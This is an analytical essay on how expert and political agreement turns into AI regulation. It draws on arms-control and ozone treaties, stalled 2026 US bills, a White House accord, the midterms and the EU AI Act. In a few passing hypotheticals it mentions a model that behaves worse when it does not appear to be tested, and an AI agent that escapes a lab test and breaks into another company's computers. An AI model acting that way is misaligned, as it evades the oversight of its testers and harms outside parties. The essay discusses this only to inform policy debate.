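An expert assessment can report disagreements instead of looking for wording that removes them. The leading example for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments commissioned the series after a 2023 summit in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the experts who write the report decide what to include. The report summarizes the evidence without recommending particular policies.

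When researchers disagree, as economists do in their predictions about jobs, the report describes the competing views, so readers can learn which questions are open and which are settled. This may be more useful to a legislature than a statement everyone likes, because members who want different laws can at least start from the same account of the evidence.

The report is long and technical, and its main readers are officials and specialists. Most voters will hear of it through a news story or a chatbot's answer, if at all, so it can't replace a shared media environment. But the much smaller group of people who write rules could all rely on it to settle disputes, even if their voters don't.

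Readers would still have to trust the report. Someone who thinks Bengio's public warnings about AI are exaggerated may discount a report he chairs. Advisers from many countries offer some protection against national bias, but less against a mistake that most specialists share. Printing minority views helps a little with that, because readers can see who disagreed and why.

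## How agreement becomes policy, or fails to

A legislature can pass a rule most voters have never heard of or ignore one that nearly all of them want, so how much public agreement AI governance needs depends on who can adopt a rule and who can stop it. A duty to test new AI models needs enough votes to pass, compliance from a few companies, and a public that doesn't elect someone to repeal it. These requirements are easier to meet than those of the pandemic, but the United States had not met them by December 2026.

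### One rule, several reasons

People can support the same rule without agreeing on why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, an idea he developed in the 1990s to explain how judges with different philosophies can reach the same verdict. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is a famous example. According to the philosopher Jacques Maritain, people with violently opposed ideologies said they could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

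Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea of incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy. They wanted to reconcile experts who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, with experts who worry about far more powerful systems in the future. They recommend such an agreement when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared problem can't wait. For example, both camps might discourage researchers from publishing work that others could misuse, one to stop criminals and the other to slow the spread of dangerous future systems. Stix and Maas do not test this proposal, and experts in one field have more in common than the voters of two parties do.

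Suppose a bill would require outside testers to examine every powerful AI model before its release. A school nurse supports it because chatbots have harmed children, a retired colonel supports it for national security, and a programmer supports it for fear that people will lose control of AI systems. They follow different media, and each thinks the other two are worried about the wrong thing, but all three can still vote for the same candidate who backs the bill.

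### Where the agreement breaks

People who support the same law can still disagree when someone has to apply it. Suppose a new model gives children safe answers and refuses to help with weapons, but behaves worse when nothing suggests it is being tested. The nurse and the colonel would release it, and the programmer would not. They never agreed on what the law was for, so an agency or a court will have to decide.

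The agreement can also break down if the law becomes more burdensome. Suppose the nurse would accept a delay of two months for testing, the colonel three months and the programmer a year. All three support the law while testing takes six weeks. If it grows to ten weeks, the nurse stops supporting the law, and at four months only the programmer still does. A poll taken when the law passed would have shown unanimous support, with no sign that it depended on how long testing took.

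Stix and Maas recognize that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits. A quick deal on one policy can also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Their worst case is a vague agreement, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement and requires nothing of anyone. They advise tying the agreement to a specific action, such as a certificate that requires named safety tests. This would make the agreement less vague, but it would not keep the nurse's support at ten weeks.

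### Treaties between rivals

Countries with almost no media in common have agreed on rules for dangerous technology. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, where the government controlled the press, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side's defenses against nuclear missiles. The reasoning was that each new defense gave the other side a reason to build more missiles, and that a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first.

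Stix and Maas give much of the credit to a group of technical and social scientists who opposed missile defenses. The group kept to a few concrete policy goals its members agreed on and built links to American officials and Soviet scientists. It did not have to persuade the Soviet public, and few American voters needed to understand the theory of deterrence.

Expert contacts would probably not have been enough without a way to catch cheating. Each side could watch the other's missile sites by satellite, and the treaty forbade interfering with the satellites. In 1983 the United States spotted by satellite a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. The two countries also signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but that treaty didn't provide for inspections, and satellites can't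 show what is growing in a laboratory. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for about 20 more years.

The ABM Treaty ran into the same two problems as the testing law. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted defenses in space, announced a new interpretation that would let it test lasers and other technologies that barely existed in 1972. Senator Sam Nunn and others objected that the Senate had approved a stricter treaty. The treaty survived that dispute, but the United States withdrew in 2002 because its government now thought the limits left the country exposed to missiles from smaller states.

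### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a full phaseout, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

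Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before there was agreement on all the facts. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone loss over Antarctica, and some of the strongest evidence would come from research flights that were still under way. To allow for new evidence, the treaty required regular scientific reviews and let its members tighten the limits, which they first did in 1990.

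The structure of the industry also helped. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, came out for international limits in 1986 and could hope to sell the substitutes. Treaty members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so those countries could not simply take over the market. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

Scientists can detect cheating on the CFC ban by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC were rising again, and a year later researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

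Public concern mattered too, especially early on. Many American shoppers began avoiding CFC spray cans in the 1970s, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. But the American and Japanese governments could agree without their publics following the same news.

### What AI shares with these cases

| | Missile defenses | Ozone | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of actors** | Two governments | A few large chemical companies | A few leading companies, perhaps many more as costs fall |
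| **Ways to catch cheating** | Satellites could see missile sites | Instruments can measure CFCs in the air | Large data centers are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| **Substitutes** | Each side could still deter an attack with its own missiles | Other chemicals | None for the most powerful models |
| **Expert channels** | American and Soviet scientists | International scientific reviews | The *International AI Safety Report* and meetings of Chinese and Western scientists |

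International cooperation on AI is strongest among experts. Leading Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Governments have also reached at least one agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make, since it required neither country to give up anything it wanted, and neither can check whether the other keeps it.

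Verification is a much bigger problem because a finished AI model is a computer file that someone can copy and hide. In that respect it is more like a laboratory culture than a missile site. But training the most powerful models still takes enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors might be able to monitor training even if they could not find every copy.

The lack of a substitute is a serious obstacle to a general slowdown, but a smaller one to narrow bans. A company can sell a useful AI agent that does not copy itself to other computers, much as DuPont could sell a refrigerant that did not destroy ozone. Rivals will therefore probably agree first to ban abilities that few customers want.

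### Popular bills that stall

In the United States, large majorities of both parties support safeguards on AI, and legislators from both parties have written bills to create them. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate by mid-September, but doubted that they would act quickly.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several proposals, each with a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers that include loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A separate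 Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Two senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a recorded vote unless someone objects. Republican John Kennedy tried it in September with the AI Emergency Button Act and failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). About two weeks later, a Republican objection blocked Democrat Mark Warner's AI safety bill, while his bills on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency passed the Senate (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

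Unanimous consent is hard to get even for a popular bill. If each of the 100 senators had only a 2 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of no objections would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

The ordinary route was slow as well. By late September, talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying his committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

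One obstacle is disagreement over whether federal law should override state laws, which has little to do with how dangerous AI is. The Obernolte-Trahan bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, and the Senate draft would also override state laws. Companies generally prefer one national rule to many local ones. But since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so a weak federal law could leave Americans with fewer protections than they have now. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. The nurse, the colonel and the programmer could easily disagree about this too, since they agreed on the test without settling who should write it.

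### The White House accord

The one national agreement of 2026 did not go through Congress. On September 29, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, whose commitments are voluntary.

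The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials and the companies met and agreed on some. By December 31, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

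The accord looks much like an incompletely theorized agreement. Trump was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax two weeks before he published the accord. He didn't have to change his mind to want models that "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as the White House put it in December. A company could want the same thing because it fears losing control of its models, or because a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is bad for business.

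The agreement is also weak. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset its client. The White House statement does not specify what happens if an auditor finds a dangerous model. A company could leave the accord if its auditor recommended a costly delay, the same point at which the colonel and the nurse abandoned the testing law.

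### What the midterms settled

The November midterms gave voters a more direct chance to influence AI policy. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that pro-AI campaign groups achieved little with their spending. But the results are weaker evidence of voters' views on AI than either side would like.

AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $72.3 million, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*. Those favoring fast development spent $27.9 million, and those favoring safety rules or opposing the power of AI companies spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future, a network whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Two groups hostile to AI companies targeted ten candidates between them, and both groups opposed Ohio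 senator Jon Husted. All ten lost, but nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

A third network, Public First, backed candidates of both parties who favored safety rules, so its record separates the effect of money from the effect of party a little better. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the network. The network's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, as one would expect if the national swing mattered more than AI.

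Polls seem to disagree about how much voters cared about AI. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) likewise reports that a majority considered data centers a top issue. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that in a postelection poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. The results probably differ because someone can call five issues "major" but can name only one as the main reason for a vote. Politicians should therefore expect few people to vote mainly on AI, even though many consider it important.

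The clearest result came from local ballots, where voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found big majorities opposed to building them in their own communities. Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)). Voters could oppose a data center without agreeing on anything else, so the local measures are poor evidence of support for safety tests.

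### Why there is no federal law

Audience fragmentation is a weak explanation for the stalled bills. Voters in the two parties want many of the same safeguards, and Republicans and Democrats sponsor bills together. If fragmentation were the main obstacle, we would expect the parties' voters to want different safeguards, or legislators to be unaware of the danger. Other explanations fit better, though they are hard to separate.

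One reason agreement can fail to become policy is that the public shares a concern about AI but hasn't agreed on what to do about it. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) describes Democrats as similarly united on urgency but divided on policy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators, while Senator Ruben Gallego wants a special committee to investigate AI. A voter who tells a pollster that AI needs "guardrails" hasn't said which of these proposals they prefer.

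Lobbying is another obstacle. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, argues that neither party dares to oppose the AI industry, even though 62 percent of respondents to a Politico poll said they would stop developing AI if they saw signs that it could destroy humanity. The question was hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of support for any law. Still, the fear of industry money is plausible. A super PAC can frighten politicians without winning, and Leading the Future, an industry super PAC, ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. But the industry's opponents outspent it and did better, so if fear of its money was the main obstacle, legislators should be bolder in 2027. These spending totals leave out ordinary lobbying, which may matter more once a bill reaches committee.

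Politicians don't always share the positions of the groups that spend money to elect them, either. In September Mike Rogers, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that AI development must slow down. A pro-AI group still spent about $1 million to support him, and he lost.

Competition with China gives legislators a substantive reason to hesitate. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the United States would lose its edge over China if it stopped developing AI. This is a better argument against a unilateral pause than against a six-week test. Rivalry can also lead to mutual limits, as it did with the ABM Treaty, in which each side accepted limits because the other did too.

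Presidential opposition fits the timing best. Trump opposes restrictions on AI companies, and Basu expected any meaningful regulation to face a veto. When Trump wanted an agreement, he got one within weeks. Some Republicans disagree with him. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", but he was retiring and had no primary to fear. Hawley wants to formalize the government's informal testing.

His opposition matters so much because American lawmaking gives many people the power to block a bill.

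| Route | Who can stop it | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent in the Senate | Any one senator | Objections stopped both AI safety bills described above |
| Ordinary federal law | A majority of the House, 41 senators in most cases, or the president | No general AI safety law by early December |
| Voluntary accord | The president, or any company for its own part | Six companies signed |
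| Local ballot measure | A majority of local voters | The side opposing data centers won 40 of 41 |

Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, but Democrats would need many Republican votes even after their gains. Basu considered a consensus on federal regulation almost unimaginable before early 2029, when Trump's term ends.

Media fragmentation may still matter indirectly. Republican legislators might find it easier to defy the president if their voters regularly heard from sources that disagreed with him. But Bolsonaro's supporters in Brazil seem to have followed him without a partisan cable channel, so a president's influence over a party doesn't depend entirely on divided media. If Trump endorsed one of the bills and it passed within months, with media audiences as divided as before, that would be strong evidence that his opposition had been the main obstacle.

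### Many languages, one law

The European Union has 27 member countries, 24 official languages and no newscast that most of its citizens watch. Yet it passed the AI Act in 2024. The European Parliament voted for it by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions, and all 27 governments endorsed it.

One reason is that EU lawmaking gives fewer people a veto. The European Commission drafts the laws, and a law of this kind needs support from 55 percent of member countries, representing 65 percent of the population, and a majority in Parliament. A single reluctant government can't stop it. The act also built on existing product safety rules, so legislators did not first have to agree on a theory of AI risk.

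Economic rivalry nearly stopped the AI Act. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots, partly to protect European companies trying to catch up with American ones. Negotiators reached a compromise that December after a marathon session.

The EU now has the same problems with cost and interpretation as any other coalition. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, after companies complained about the burden. The act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing is done in "real world conditions". The act does not specify whether that phrase covers an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory test and breaks into another company's computers.

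The BBC reaches most people in Britain, yet the country still has no general AI law. The government has chosen to put other things first. Vetoes can't explain the lack of a law, since a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law it wants. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

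The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact could reach further than the AI Act. But it could also become the vague kind of agreement that Stix and Maas warn against, because almost any government could promise to keep humans in control while meaning something different by it. A compact would be harder to sign but much more useful if it specified who would carry out the independent checks and what a country must do when a model fails one.

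The EU and Britain show that a society can pass a major AI law without a shared media environment, and that a widely used public broadcaster does not guarantee such a law. They can't show that shared media are irrelevant to AI law, because the two also differ in many other ways.

### Whether agreement would come in time

A visible disaster can produce agreement quickly. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, but only 28 months after the report of ozone loss over Antarctica. Scientists expect the ozone layer there to recover around 2066. The world could wait for visible damage because the damage grew slowly and is reversible.

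If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, its developer can shut it down and legislators can learn from the incident. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or a virus that someone has made with it. Laws also take time, even after everyone agrees they are necessary. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Suppose a dangerous ability reaches freely downloadable models one year after the first accident with a private model. A law that took two years after that accident would arrive a year too late, even if the public was united.

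Haste has its own dangers. Congress approved the Gulf of Tonkin resolution within days, on false information. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Senate had passed it 98 to 1. The government later used one section of the act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. After this became public in 2013, a federal oversight board found no terrorism investigation in which the program had made a concrete difference against a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the section was about to expire and needed a new vote.

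An expiry date can protect a country from a law it agreed on too hastily, but it would also give opponents of a good AI law a chance to let it lapse. Regular reviews, like those under the Montreal Protocol, are an alternative that keeps the rule in force while the evidence improves. Stix and Maas argue that public perceptions and interests harden over time, so waiting for perfect agreement may mean losing a compromise that is possible now.

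Legislators could also pass a rule before a disaster and have its expensive parts take effect only if tests find a particular danger. For example, a law could require strict controls on any model that measurably improves a novice's ability to make a biological weapon. As with a ban on self-replication, people who consider the danger remote and people who consider it imminent could both vote for it. They would still have to agree on who runs the test and what counts as a positive result, which is easier before anyone knows which company's model will fail.
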